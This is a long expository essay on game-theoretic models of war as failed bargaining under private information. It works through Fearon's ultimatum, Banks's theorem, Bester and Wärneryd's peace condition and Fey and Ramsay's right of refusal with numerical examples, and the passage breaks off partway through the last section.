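# When a settlement can prevent war between two sides that each know only their own strength

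## The problem as it stood in 1995: a war both sides would rather avoid

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a stretch of territory or the revenue from an oil field. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, but fighting destroys lives, money and part of the territory's value. Both sides know this before they fight. So there is always an agreement that would leave both better off than war, and the theory tries to explain why they sometimes fail to reach one.

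Economists met the same puzzle in labour disputes, and lawsuits that go to trial raise it too. In 1932 John Hicks blamed costly delays in wage negotiations on mistakes and irrational behaviour. A year later the sociologist E. T. Hiller suggested that unions and employers strike because they can estimate their relative strength only by fighting. Sanchez-Pages's *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information* traces back to Hiller the modern answer, which is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not and has reasons to exaggerate that strength.

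If private knowledge is the obstacle, a better way of negotiating might remove it, such as a mediator, secret talks, or a rule about who makes the first offer. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies what any set of rules can achieve among people with private information, can be used to examine whether any procedure could guarantee peace.

### The divisions that both sides prefer to war

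The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle the form that most later work uses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both above zero and measured against the value of the prize. A side that cares little about the prize therefore has a high cost, even if it would lose few soldiers. A side's war payoff is what it expects from fighting, which is p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

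The two war payoffs add up to 1 − cA − cB, which is less than the prize. Any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB leaves both sides better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of fighting, cA + cB.

Fearon's illustration uses $100. Two people can split the money however they agree, or each can pay $20 to fight for it with a 50% chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so in whole dollars both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. For given costs, unequal strength moves this range but doesn't change its width. If A would win 80% of the time and fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize, both still prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 of it.

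Many later authors instead assume that war destroys part of the prize, leaving only a share θ for the winner. The war payoffs are then θp and θ(1 − p), which add up to θ. The conclusion is the same, since θ is below 1.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Neither side may prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a sure half. And the sides must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some split to fall within the range. He also treats war as a lottery that ends the dispute, but Sanchez-Pages objects that about 65% of wars between states end in a negotiated settlement. This objection matters a good deal for the study of how wars end, but less for whether talks can prevent one, because a war payoff can include whatever a side expects to settle for after some fighting.

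### Three explanations that survive

In Fearon's view, several familiar accounts of war do not explain why the two sides pass up a division that both prefer. Two of them start from the facts that no world government stops states from attacking each other and that a leader may expect to gain more from a war than it costs. Fearon found three explanations that do account for this choice when leaders are rational and bear the costs of war themselves.

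One explanation for such a war is that the stakes may be indivisible. A dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold, set off the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon thought this explanation was logically sound but rarely important, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisible stakes are really a case of the next problem.

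One obstacle to a settlement is commitment. Both sides may see a good division but know that one of them would later break it. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whichever side attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side can then expect 0.55 from striking first, so each needs at least 0.55 to stay at peace, and together they need more than the whole prize. Agreements better than war exist, but no one can enforce them. The same problem arises when one side is growing stronger and cannot promise to keep its future demands modest, or when the disputed land is a source of military power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union largely because Finnish leaders believed Stalin would use them to press for more.

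The remaining explanation is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own army and their own willingness to fight that the opponent does not, and they get a better deal if the opponent overestimates both. The mechanism-design work addresses this explanation. It assumes a divisible prize throughout and mostly sets commitment problems aside, so any war that remains is caused by private information.

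The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Such a disagreement can close the bargaining range. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split satisfies both. But rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon concludes that the disagreement has to come from information that only one side holds. This leaves the question of why that side wouldn't share it.

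### An ultimatum that risks war on purpose

Fearon's answer starts with a simple negotiation in which side A names the share it wants and side B accepts or fights. Both agree on the odds of winning, but A does not know B's cost of fighting.

Take numbers. Each side would win half the time, A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, all values equally likely. A's war payoff is 0.4. B's lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and only B knows where. If A demands 0.5 + d, B receives 0.5 − d and fights whenever its cost is below d, which happens with probability d/0.4, or 2.5d. A's expected payoff is therefore

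2.5d × 0.4 + (1 − 2.5d) × (0.5 + d) = 0.5 + 0.75d − 2.5d²,

and this is largest at d = 0.15.

| A demands | B is left with | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.400 |

So A offers 0.35 and accepts a 37.5% risk of war, although every possible B would have taken an even split. The offer is rational because the extra 0.15 that A collects from a B with a higher cost more than makes up for the risk of a war worth only 0.4 to A. A's expected payoff rises by 0.056, while B's drops by 0.122, from 0.5 to about 0.38. The difference is the expected loss from fighting.

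The more war would cost the proposer, the less risk of war it takes. With these numbers the chance of war is 0.5 − 1.25cA, where cA is A's cost of war, and it falls to zero once cA reaches 0.4. More generally, Fearon proves for a wide class of distributions that if the proposer's cost is small enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

B would like to prevent this by talking to A before A names a demand. But if B can say anything it likes and some announcement led A to ask for less, every B would make that announcement, however much fighting would really hurt it, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that A makes the same demand as it would if B said nothing, and that the risk of war does not change. His proof covers the cases in which A does not choose its demand at random, and he conjectured that the rest behave the same way. An announcement can inform A only if making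 it has a drawback that a less determined side would not accept, and the obvious examples, like mobilising troops, can themselves bring on the war.

July 1914 fits this account well. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have given it whether or not it meant to fight, and the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon's example of private information about strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because Russia would not have believed assurances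 alone and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

Fearon himself doubted that secrets about strength often matter. If they did, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought, and he knew of no crisis in which this had clearly happened. Leaders do, however, often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, criticises Fearon for suggesting that rival states could gain by pooling what they know. Wärneryd points out that exchanging information gives each side a reason to lie. The criticism is fair if that step of Fearon's argument is taken alone, but Fearon reaches the same conclusion by the end, as the ultimatum shows.

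### From one game to every procedure

In the ultimatum game, A has all the bargaining power and uses it greedily, so the rules themselves may cause the war. Counter-offers or a go-between might change the result. Testing a few more games would not settle this, because small changes in the rules often overturn the conclusions. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* cites a model of alternating offers in which a small change in timing produces outcomes without the gamble that drives Fearon's result. Nobody can say what the true rules are in a crisis, since either side might speak first, call in a third party or attack during the talks.

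Mechanism design avoids having to choose particular bargaining rules. A side's type is what it privately knows about its own strength or its own cost of fighting. Following John Harsanyi's work of 1967–68, theorists suppose that chance draws each side's type and that both sides know the odds. Economists call these odds the common prior. In the ultimatum, B's type is its cost of fighting, and under the common prior every cost from 0 to 0.4 is equally likely.

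In a second example, each side knows only its own strength. Each is strong or weak with probability one half. A strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equally matched sides each win half the time. A strong side therefore expects to win 65% of the time (the average of 80% and 50%), and a weak side expects to win 35%. If two strong sides meet, each thinks its chance of winning is 65%. These estimates add up to 130%, even though neither side has reasoned badly.

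A mechanism is any procedure that turns what the sides say or do into a division or a war. It can be as informal as talks between the sides or as formal as arbitration. In a direct mechanism, each side reports its type, truthfully or not, and a fixed rule assigns the outcome. The mechanism is incentive compatible if no type gains by pretending to be another when the other side is honest.

The revelation principle connects these results. For any equilibrium of any procedure, some incentive compatible direct mechanism yields exactly the same outcomes. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans from which neither side gains by departing alone. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to games with private information. One was Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, which became a journal article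 in 1979.

Fey and Ramsay demonstrate it with a small crisis game. Side 2 holds the prize, and side 1 can challenge for it. If side 1 does, side 2 either gives up the prize or resists. If side 2 resists, side 1 either backs down or fights. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war. War costs a side 0.1 with probability 80% and 0.8 with probability 20%, and each side knows only its own cost. War is then worth 0.4 to a low-cost type and −0.3 to a high-cost type.

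In one equilibrium both types of side 1 challenge. A low-cost side 2 resists and a high-cost one gives in. When side 1 meets resistance, its low-cost type fights and its high-cost type backs down. Now replace the whole drama with a form on which each side ticks "low" or "high", and assign to each pair of answers whatever those two types would have ended up with in the game:

| | Side 2 reports low | Side 2 reports high |
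|---|---|---|
| Side 1 reports low | War | Side 1 gets the prize |
| Side 1 reports high | Side 2 keeps the prize | Side 1 gets the prize |

Each side does better by telling the truth on this form. A low-cost side 1 expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 if it tells the truth and 0.2 if it claims a high cost. A high-cost side 1 expects 0.2 if it tells the truth and −0.04 if it bluffs, because bluffing leads to a war it would rather avoid four times out of five. A low-cost side 2 expects 0.52 from the truth and 0 from lying, and a high-cost side 2 expects 0 from the truth and −0.04 from lying.

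The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, proves in a few lines that any equilibrium outcome of a procedure can also be reached through a direct mechanism in which each side reports its type truthfully. In the original procedure, each type sends some message or follows some course of action. The direct mechanism takes a side's reported type and does on its behalf what that type would have done. If a type could gain by reporting falsely, it could already have gained in the original procedure by imitating the other type, and then the original plans would not have been an equilibrium.

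The revelation principle is most useful for showing when peace cannot be guaranteed. With two types on each side, every equilibrium of every negotiation, from a single ultimatum to years of shuttle diplomacy, reduces to a two-by-two table like this one. If no table without war satisfies the incentive constraints, no negotiation can guarantee peace. A table without war that satisfies them shows only that some equilibrium of some procedure is peaceful. The same procedure may have other equilibria in which war can occur, and the principle does not ensure that the two sides would settle on the peaceful one.

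Fey and Ramsay also require agreement to be voluntary, because states, unlike a buyer and seller whose contract a court can enforce, can walk away and attack. Each side must have some move that, whatever the other does, leads either to war or to a settlement at least as good for it as war. The ultimatum meets this condition because B can reject the offer and A can demand the whole prize, which B will either fight over or hand over. The condition is stricter than the usual one in economics, where people decide whether to take part before they see the final terms. Here a side can refuse after it sees them, when it may have learned something about its opponent. In the strong-and-weak example, a strong side that receives a surprisingly generous offer may infer that its opponent is weak. It then expects to win 80% of the time instead of 65%, so an offer that looked good before the talks may no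 longer be enough.

### What Banks proved about one informed side

The political scientist Jeffrey Banks applied these tools to war in 1990, five years before Fearon's article. He considered disputes in which only one side has private information. He showed that in every equilibrium of every such bargaining game, a stronger type of the informed side gets at least as good a peaceful settlement as a weaker type and runs at least as high a risk of war.

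War can still happen because a weak side is tempted to bluff. Suppose war is worth 0.3 to the weak type of the informed side and 0.5 to the strong type. A procedure gives 0.4 for certain to a side that admits weakness, and a settlement of 0.55 to a side that claims strength. If claiming strength carried no risk of war, the weak type would claim it too. To keep the weak type honest, the claim must lead to war with a probability π high enough that 0.3π + 0.55(1 − π) is no more than 0.4, so π must be at least 60%. At 60%, the strong type will still claim strength, since it expects 0.52 by doing so and only 0.4 by claiming to be weak. The risk of war separates the two types because the strong type loses less by fighting instead of settling.

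In equilibrium, the strong type does not gain by posing as weak, and the weak type does not gain by posing as strong. When these conditions are written as inequalities and added, the settlement terms cancel, leaving the result that the difference in the risk of war, multiplied by the difference in war payoffs, cannot be negative. So the stronger type never faces the lower risk of war. Because it can also refuse any settlement worse than war, its settlement cannot be the smaller one either. Fearon's ultimatum fits this pattern with only two outcomes: every B with a cost of war below 0.15 fights for certain, and all the others get 0.35.

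Banks's theorem holds for any bargaining rules, unlike Fearon's. But it only ranks types against each other and allows ties, so a procedure that gives every type the same share and never ends in war is consistent with it. The theorem also covers only disputes in which one side has no private information, whereas in 1914 nearly every side had some.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values it more. Their proof depends on the possibility that the seller values the good more, in which case there is no gain from trade. War is different because fighting always costs something, so both sides know from the start that some division would be better for both. A well-designed procedure might therefore always bring them to such a division,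 in which case the war in Fearon's model resulted from the ultimatum. Or private information on both sides might make some risk of war unavoidable under any rules. According to Sanchez-Pages, Spier showed in 1994 that no procedure can guarantee an out-of-court settlement if a trial would waste too little of what is at stake, but the matching results for war came later.

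## 1998 to 2006: the prize must cover what both strongest types expect from war

In a September 1998 working paper from the Stockholm School of Economics, *Conflict Resolution Under Asymmetric Information*, Bester and Wärneryd studied two sides that each know their own strength but not the other's. They proved that if war destroys a small enough part of the prize, every settlement procedure leaves some risk of war. The journal version, *Conflict and the Social Contract* (2006), takes its title from the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would give up their liberties to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace among them. Bester and Wärneryd treat the sovereign as the designer of a mechanism and ask whether it could offer terms that neither side would reject in favour of fighting.

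In one of their examples, two countries negotiate over the fishing waters between them and go to war if the talks fail. If both strengths were public, some settlement would suit both countries, for the reason Fearon gave. Private strength changes this because A's chance of winning depends on B's strength, so A has to guess its own payoff from war. In Fearon's ultimatum, where B's secret was its cost of war, A could work out its own payoff without knowing that secret.

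In the model, war leaves a share θ of the prize, and a side's chance of winning rises with its own strength and falls with its opponent's. The two strengths are independent. Each side decides whether to take part in a mechanism when it knows its own strength but not yet the terms, and it takes part if it expects to get at least as much as it would from war. This requirement is weaker than Fey and Ramsay's voluntary agreement.

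### Trades not worth making, and trials that cost little

The best-known precedent was the impossibility theorem for trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite 1983) works through a case in which the buyer and the seller each value an object at anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the object more, they would gain 1/6 on average. But a buyer with a high valuation could understate it to pay less, and a seller with a low valuation could overstate it to be paid more, so a procedure that gets honest answers has to leave each of them part of the gain. These rewards average 1/6 for each trader, or 1/3 in all, which is twice what the trade creates. An outsider would have to add the missing 1/6. Without an outsider, the best procedure makes the trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least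 1/4, which happens in 28% of cases, although trade would be worthwhile in half of them.

The theorem assumes that trade may not be worthwhile and that each side's valuation can fall anywhere in a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite show why the second assumption matters with an example in which the seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade, because only a seller who values the object at 1 and a buyer who values it at 3 will accept it. If even a little probability falls on the values in between, no procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade.

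Bester and Wärneryd's result needs neither condition. Every pair of types gains exactly 1 − θ by settling, and two types on each side are enough. The obstacle to peace is that a side that refuses to settle gets a war, which is worth more to the strong than to the weak, whereas a buyer who walks away from a trade gains nothing, whatever his valuation.

Lawsuits are closer to wars in this respect, since a party with a good case expects more from a trial. *Pretrial Bargaining and the Design of Fee-Shifting Rules* (Spier 1994) finds that settlement is most likely under a rule that allocates legal costs according to how close the court's award comes to what the parties announced before the trial. *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno 2016) explains that the parties' settlement bids set a threshold under this rule. The plaintiff pays the costs if the award falls below the threshold,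 and the defendant pays if it is above. A plaintiff who exaggerates therefore raises his own chance of paying.

Bester and Wärneryd see two differences between their result and Spier's on cheap trials. Her proof relies on a particular statistical link between what the parties know and what the court awards, whereas theirs needs only that a stronger side wins more often. Her mechanism also continues to work after the trial, because a judge can make one party pay the costs. After a war the winner takes what is left, so a peace procedure must get honest answers without such penalties.

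### Why every type must get the same

If a procedure never ends in war, a side's share depends only on what it says about its strength, because actual strength matters only in a fight. If one claim led to a larger share on average than another, every type would make that claim. So in a procedure that is incentive compatible and never ends in war, all types of a side must expect the same payoff.

In the running example, each side is strong or weak with probability one half. Suppose a mediator proposes an even split between equals and 60–40 in favour of a strong side that meets a weak one. A side that reports being strong then expects 0.55 of the prize, and a side that reports being weak expects 0.45. Weak sides would therefore report being strong too, so the mediator would receive only reports of strength and everyone would get an even split.

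Call the common payoff V₁ for all types of side 1 and V₂ for all types of side 2. In every settlement the two shares add up to 1, so the averages do as well, and V₁ + V₂ = 1. Now consider whether each type would take part. The strongest type of a side has the highest war payoff, so if V₁ is enough for the strongest type of side 1, it is enough for all the others. Let P₁ be that type's chance of winning, averaged over all the opponents it might meet, and P₂ the same for the strongest type of side 2. Peace then requires

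V₁ ≥ θP₁ and V₂ ≥ θP₂, with V₁ + V₂ = 1.

These have a solution exactly when θP₁ + θP₂ is no more than 1. This is the peace condition: the war payoffs of the two strongest types must not add up to more than the prize. Solved for the surviving share, it reads

θ ≤ θ̂ = 1 / (P₁ + P₂).

If war would leave more than θ̂ of the prize intact, no procedure of any kind can guarantee peace.

In the running example, a strong side expects to win 65% of the time, so its war payoff is 0.65θ, where θ is the share of the prize that survives war. Two strong sides together need 1.3θ, which equals the whole prize when θ is θ̂ = 1/1.3, or about 0.769. A procedure can therefore guarantee peace if war would destroy at least about 23% of the prize. If war would destroy 20%, each strong side insists on at least 0.52, and together they want 1.04, which is more than the whole prize.

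The threshold lies strictly between one half and 1. It is below 1 because each strongest type may face a weaker opponent, which makes P₁ and P₂ add up to more than 1. It is above one half because neither type can be certain of winning. So for any given uncertainty about strength, no procedure can rule out war if war destroys little enough of the prize.

Surprisingly, this can happen even when the strongest types are rare. What a side's strongest type expects from war depends on the chance that its opponent is strong, not on the chance that the side itself is strong. If that type is possible at all, a settlement guaranteed to prevent war must give it at least what it expects from fighting, and must give the side's weaker types as much so that they have no reason to pretend to be strong. In the running example with θ at 0.7, a weak side expects only 0.245 from war but must get the same settlement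 as a strong one, which expects 0.455.

The equal-payoff step has held up. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) adds the penalties leaders face at home for how they settle, and again finds that a leader's payoff cannot depend on private information in any procedure that never ends in war. Bester and Wärneryd's assumption that the two strengths are independent looks more questionable, since rivals who watch each other tend to arm together. *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel, 2009) studies a related bargaining problem in which each party privately knows the value of its alternative to agreement and can veto any deal. Inefficiency remains in that problem whatever the correlation, as long as both parties hold private information.

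### A fixed split is enough

When the peace condition holds, someone can secure peace by proposing a division, the same for all types, which both sides accept. Neither side can gain by lying, because the proposal does not depend on what anyone says. In the running example with θ at 0.7, any division that gives each side at least 0.455 works, so the proposer can choose anything from 45.5–54.5 to 54.5–45.5. As θ rises, this range shrinks, and at 0.769 only the even split is left.

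Bester and Wärneryd also prove that any mechanism that never ends in war gives every type the same expected payoff as some fixed split. Rounds of talks or confidential reports might change the shares that particular pairs receive, but they cannot raise what any type expects without lowering what the other side expects.

If war destroys more than half the prize, an even split always prevents it, because even a side certain to win would expect less than half from fighting. The proposer does not need to know the odds in that case, but needs to know more as the strongest types' combined claims approach the whole prize. Suppose war leaves 80% of the prize, and side 1 is strong with probability 80% and side 2 with probability 50%. The strong type of side 1 expects to win 65% of the time, so it needs at least 0.52 of the prize. The strong type of side 2 faces an opponent more likely to be strong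 and expects to win 56% of the time, so it needs at least 0.448. These claims add up to 0.968, so peace is possible, but an even split would fail because side 1 must get between 0.52 and 0.552.

### Why weak opponents make peace harder

The peace condition implies that peace is harder to secure when fewer sides are strong, even though the strong are the ones tempted to fight.

| Chance that each side is weak | Strong side's chance of winning | Highest θ at which a procedure can guarantee peace |
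|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 0.893 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.769 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.676 |

A strong side demands more when most of its possible opponents are weak, because it expects an easy victory, and the weaker types of that side must then get as much. Bester and Wärneryd prove that, for any distribution of strength, θ̂ rises when a side becomes likelier to be strong, because the other side's strongest type then expects less from war. They compare this result with the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that "he who desires peace should prepare for war", though they take arms as given and leave open whether anyone would choose to build them.

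They also see support for Blainey, who held that war is less likely when one side is much stronger, over Hans Morgenthau and others who trusted a balance of power. The running example supports Blainey only in part. When each side has a 50% chance of being strong, the threshold is 0.769. Raising side 1's chance to 80% raises the threshold to 0.826, which makes settlement easier. If side 1's chance stays at 50% and side 2 is instead weak 80% of the time, side 1 is again the likely winner, but the threshold falls to 0.719. Inequality therefore has no fixed effect in this model. Settlement becomes easier when a side is more likely to be strong, because its opponent has more reason to fear it.

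Whether peace can be guaranteed is a separate question from how often war occurs. If 99% of sides were weak, the threshold would drop to 0.627, but only about 2% of disputes would involve a strong side, and the other 98% could always end in peace.

### What better information does

Bester and Wärneryd's other general result applies when extra strength has diminishing returns, so that going from weak to average raises a side's chance of winning more than going from average to strong. In that case, θ̂ falls when the opponent's strength becomes more uncertain around the same average. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total strength. A side of strength 3 then beats an opponent of strength 2 in 60% of wars. If the opponent's strength is instead 1 or 3 with equal odds, the average is still 2, but the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 62.5% (the mean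 of 75% and 50%), so uncertainty makes it more hopeful. Bester and Wärneryd therefore conclude that better information about the opponent improves the prospects of peace, and they point to the exchange of information that accompanied arms reductions in the Cold War.

That conclusion holds for information that narrows the range of possible strengths around the same average, and for information that makes both strengths public. It fails for some reports in between. Suppose inspectors publish a finding that raises the chance that side 2 is weak from 50% to 80% without ruling out that it is strong. A strong side 1 now expects to win 74% of the time, and the threshold falls from 0.769 to 0.719, as in the case above. So if war would leave 75% of the prize, a fixed split would have guaranteed peace before the report, but nothing can guarantee it afterwards. A finding in the other direction would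 have raised the threshold to 0.826. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) found a similar pattern in a different model, where the sides escalate until one concedes and learn about their own stakes. Better information makes peace more likely between equals in that model, but a one-sided gain in information between unequal sides can make it less likely.

### The least war possible above the threshold

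If θ exceeds θ̂, a procedure can still be designed to keep war rare. Bester and Wärneryd calculate the lowest possible chance of war when the two sides are alike and each can be one of two types.

As in disputes with one informed side, the risk of war deters the weak from claiming strength, so a procedure can give them less than the strong. In the running example, a bluffer gets the same settlements as a strong side but wins its wars 30 percentage points less often, whichever type it meets (50% instead of 80% against the weak, 20% instead of 50% against the strong). A weak side can therefore always obtain the strong side's payoff minus 0.3θ times the chance that a side claiming strength ends up in a war. The more often the strong fight, the less a procedure has to give the weak. Without war, the two payoffs must be equal.

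Take θ = 0.8, where the strong must get 0.52 each. The procedure with the least war splits the prize evenly between equals and gives a strong side 0.597 against a weak one. But when both sides claim strength, it lets them go to war 57% of the time. A weak side that considers bluffing then faces two possibilities:

- If the opponent is weak, the bluff pays 0.597 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.097.
- If the opponent is strong, honesty would bring 0.403. The bluff brings a war worth 0.16 in 57% of cases and an even split in the rest, which averages 0.306, a loss of 0.097.

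Since an opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, a weak side gains nothing by lying, but it would gain if war were any less likely. Two strong sides meet in a quarter of all disputes, so 14% of disputes end in war. A strong side expects 0.52 and a weak side 0.451, so two sides together expect 0.971 on average, which equals the prize of 1 minus the 0.029 that war destroys.

In this procedure, wars occur between two sides that have both truthfully said they are strong, even though each knows it would get 0.4 from fighting and would prefer an even split. If the procedure gave them that split instead, every weak side would have a reason to claim strength. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani restate the problem in *Mediation and Peace* (2015) and find that only two constraints limit the solution: the weak must not gain by claiming strength, and the strong must get at least their war payoff.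 Mediators don't order wars, so Hörner and colleagues interpret the prescribed wars as a mediator sometimes quitting, after which the conflict escalates.

Strong pairs are the first to fight because a war between two sides that both claim to be strong deters both from bluffing. A war between a strong and a weak side deters only one of them, and it harms a weak side that told the truth. Once θ exceeds 0.833 in the running example, having strong pairs fight every time is not enough to deter bluffing, so mixed pairs have to fight as well, though two weak sides never do.

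| θ | Strong pairs that fight | Mixed pairs that fight | All pairs that fight | Average loss, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 0% | 14% | 2.9% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 29% | 39% | 5.9% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 71% | 60% | 6.0% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 89% | 70% | 3.5% |

As θ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, war becomes modestly less destructive, and its frequency rises from one dispute in seven to three in five. The average loss peaks at about 6.5% of the prize when θ is near 0.87, then falls because wars become less destructive even as they become more frequent.

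By the same formulas, the minimum share of disputes that end in war can rise and then fall as weak sides become more common. With θ fixed at 0.8, it is 14% when half of all sides are weak, 24% when 70% are, and 11% when 90% are. Bester and Wärneryd prove that a strong side's own risk of war keeps rising, but when nearly all sides are weak, few disputes involve a strong side.

### Stronger sides do not always fight more

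With two types, a stronger pair never fights less than a weaker one. To test whether this holds in general, Bester and Wärneryd computed an example with four equally likely types on each side, of strength 1, 2, 3 and 4. A side's chance of winning is its strength minus 0.9, divided by the sum of that quantity for both sides. A side of strength 4 beats one of strength 1 in 97% of wars and wins 70% of the time on average, so θ̂ is 0.714.

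At θ = 0.73, just above the threshold, only sides of equal strength fight under the least-war procedure. They fight 43% of the time when both have strength 2, 60% when both have strength 3 and 74% when both have strength 4.

| Chance of war at θ = 0.8 | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strength 2 | 0% | 100% | 59% | 35% |
| Strength 3 | 0% | 59% | 75% | 100% |
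| Strength 4 | 0% | 35% | 100% | 100% |

Two sides of strength 2 always fight, while two of strength 3 settle a quarter of the time. As a side gets stronger, its risk of war against an opponent of strength 2 rises from zero to certainty and then falls.

This is consistent with Banks's theorem for disputes with one informed side. Averaged over all opponents, the risk of war is zero for strength 1, 49% for strength 2 and 59% for strengths 3 and 4, so it never falls as strength rises. Whether a type reports its strength honestly depends on the outcome it expects across all opponents, so the procedure can choose which pairs go to war. It probably chooses near-equals because exaggerating hurts a side most against them. Against a much weaker or much stronger opponent, a small gap between claimed and true strength hardly affects who would win.

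Because of these irregularities, Myerson and Satterthwaite's method for trade does not carry over to war. They found a simple rule under which traders deal only if the gain is large enough. There is no comparable rule for wars with more than two types. Bester and Wärneryd had to solve the four-type case numerically, as a linear programme, and their paper gives no general description of the procedure that makes war least likely.

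### When war costs almost nothing

They do show in general that as θ approaches 1, the chance of war under any procedure approaches a limit of at least 1 minus the chance that both sides are of the weakest possible type. In the running example the limit is 75%, because every pair fights except two weak sides. If strength varies continuously, so that no single value has positive probability, the chance of war approaches 100%. In the four-type example the chance of war is already 83% when θ is 0.9.

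A procedure must give every type at least its war payoff, and the two sides' war payoffs add up to θ on average. When θ is almost 1, these payoffs use up nearly the whole prize, so no type can get noticeably more than it would from war. The strong must then receive almost 0.3 more than the weak, as they would in war. But this gap cannot exceed 0.3θ times the chance that the strong fight, so that chance must be close to 1.

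The importance of this limit is easy to overstate, because the wars it describes destroy almost nothing, and the total loss goes to zero even as war becomes nearly certain. The result is more relevant to disputes in which fighting destroys little, such as a court case over a large sum or an election between parties that failed to form a coalition, both of which Bester and Wärneryd give as applications. For wars between states, the important question is whether the surviving share lies above or below θ̂, and their paper does not estimate that share for any actual war.

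### No one enforces the bargain

The strongest reason to doubt that the theory applies to states is that it assumes a third party who can hold both sides to the outcome, a point Bester and Wärneryd raise themselves. In the least-war procedure at θ = 0.8, a strong side that meets a weak one gets 0.597, but going to war would be worth 0.64. Without an arbitrator, the strong side would attack as soon as the terms revealed that its opponent was weak.

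They reply that the results give an upper bound on what voluntary agreement can achieve. If even an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement cannot guarantee peace, then neither can two states that negotiate alone or with a mediator who can only advise them. The calculated rates of war are therefore minimums. At θ = 0.8, at least 14% of disputes end in war, and Hörner and colleagues later asked whether mediators could keep the rate that low.

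The objection is weaker below the threshold. A fixed split is the same for all types, so neither side learns anything from the proposal that could change its mind. Every type prefers the split to war both before and after hearing the offer, so someone only has to propose the right split to prevent war.

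## 2009 to 2011: doubt about costs, doubt about strength, and outside subsidies

States have no sovereign above them, so the enforcer that Bester and Wärneryd assumed is missing from most disputes that could end in war. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay worked out the theory without one. In *Mechanism design goes to war* (2009), each side sees the terms on offer, infers what it can about the opponent from them, and only then chooses between the settlement and war. In their 2011 article on crisis bargaining, Fey and Ramsay keep this right of refusal and compare secrets about what a war would cost a side with secrets about how well it would fight.

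Both papers model the damage from war as Fearon did, subtracting a cost c₁ from side 1's war payoff and c₂ from side 2's. In the running example, a strong side's war payoff is therefore 0.65 minus its cost.

### Refusing after seeing the terms

Bester and Wärneryd only require a side's settlements to be as good as war on average. Fey and Ramsay require each settlement to be as good as war, given what the side learns from the offer, so a strong side can turn down a generous offer that shows its opponent is weak.

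The stricter requirement does not change the condition for peace. If every offer is at least as good as war once a side has seen it, the offers are also at least as good as war on average, because learning from offers cannot change a side's average estimate of its chances. For example, a strong side that learns its opponent's type expects to win 80% of the time in half of all cases and 50% in the other half, which averages to 65%. Any procedure that passes the stricter test therefore passes the weaker one too. Where Bester and Wärneryd found that no procedure could guarantee peace, none can with a right of refusal either.

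When the peace condition holds, a fixed split passes both tests because it reveals nothing about either side. The tests give different results only when the prize is too small for a fixed split, because a procedure must then offer different terms to different types.

### When only the cost of war is secret

In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments, but it did not know how far Hitler would go to get the territory he wanted. Fey and Ramsay use this as their example of doubt about costs. In the model, both sides know the probability p that side 1 would win, and each privately knows its own cost of fighting.

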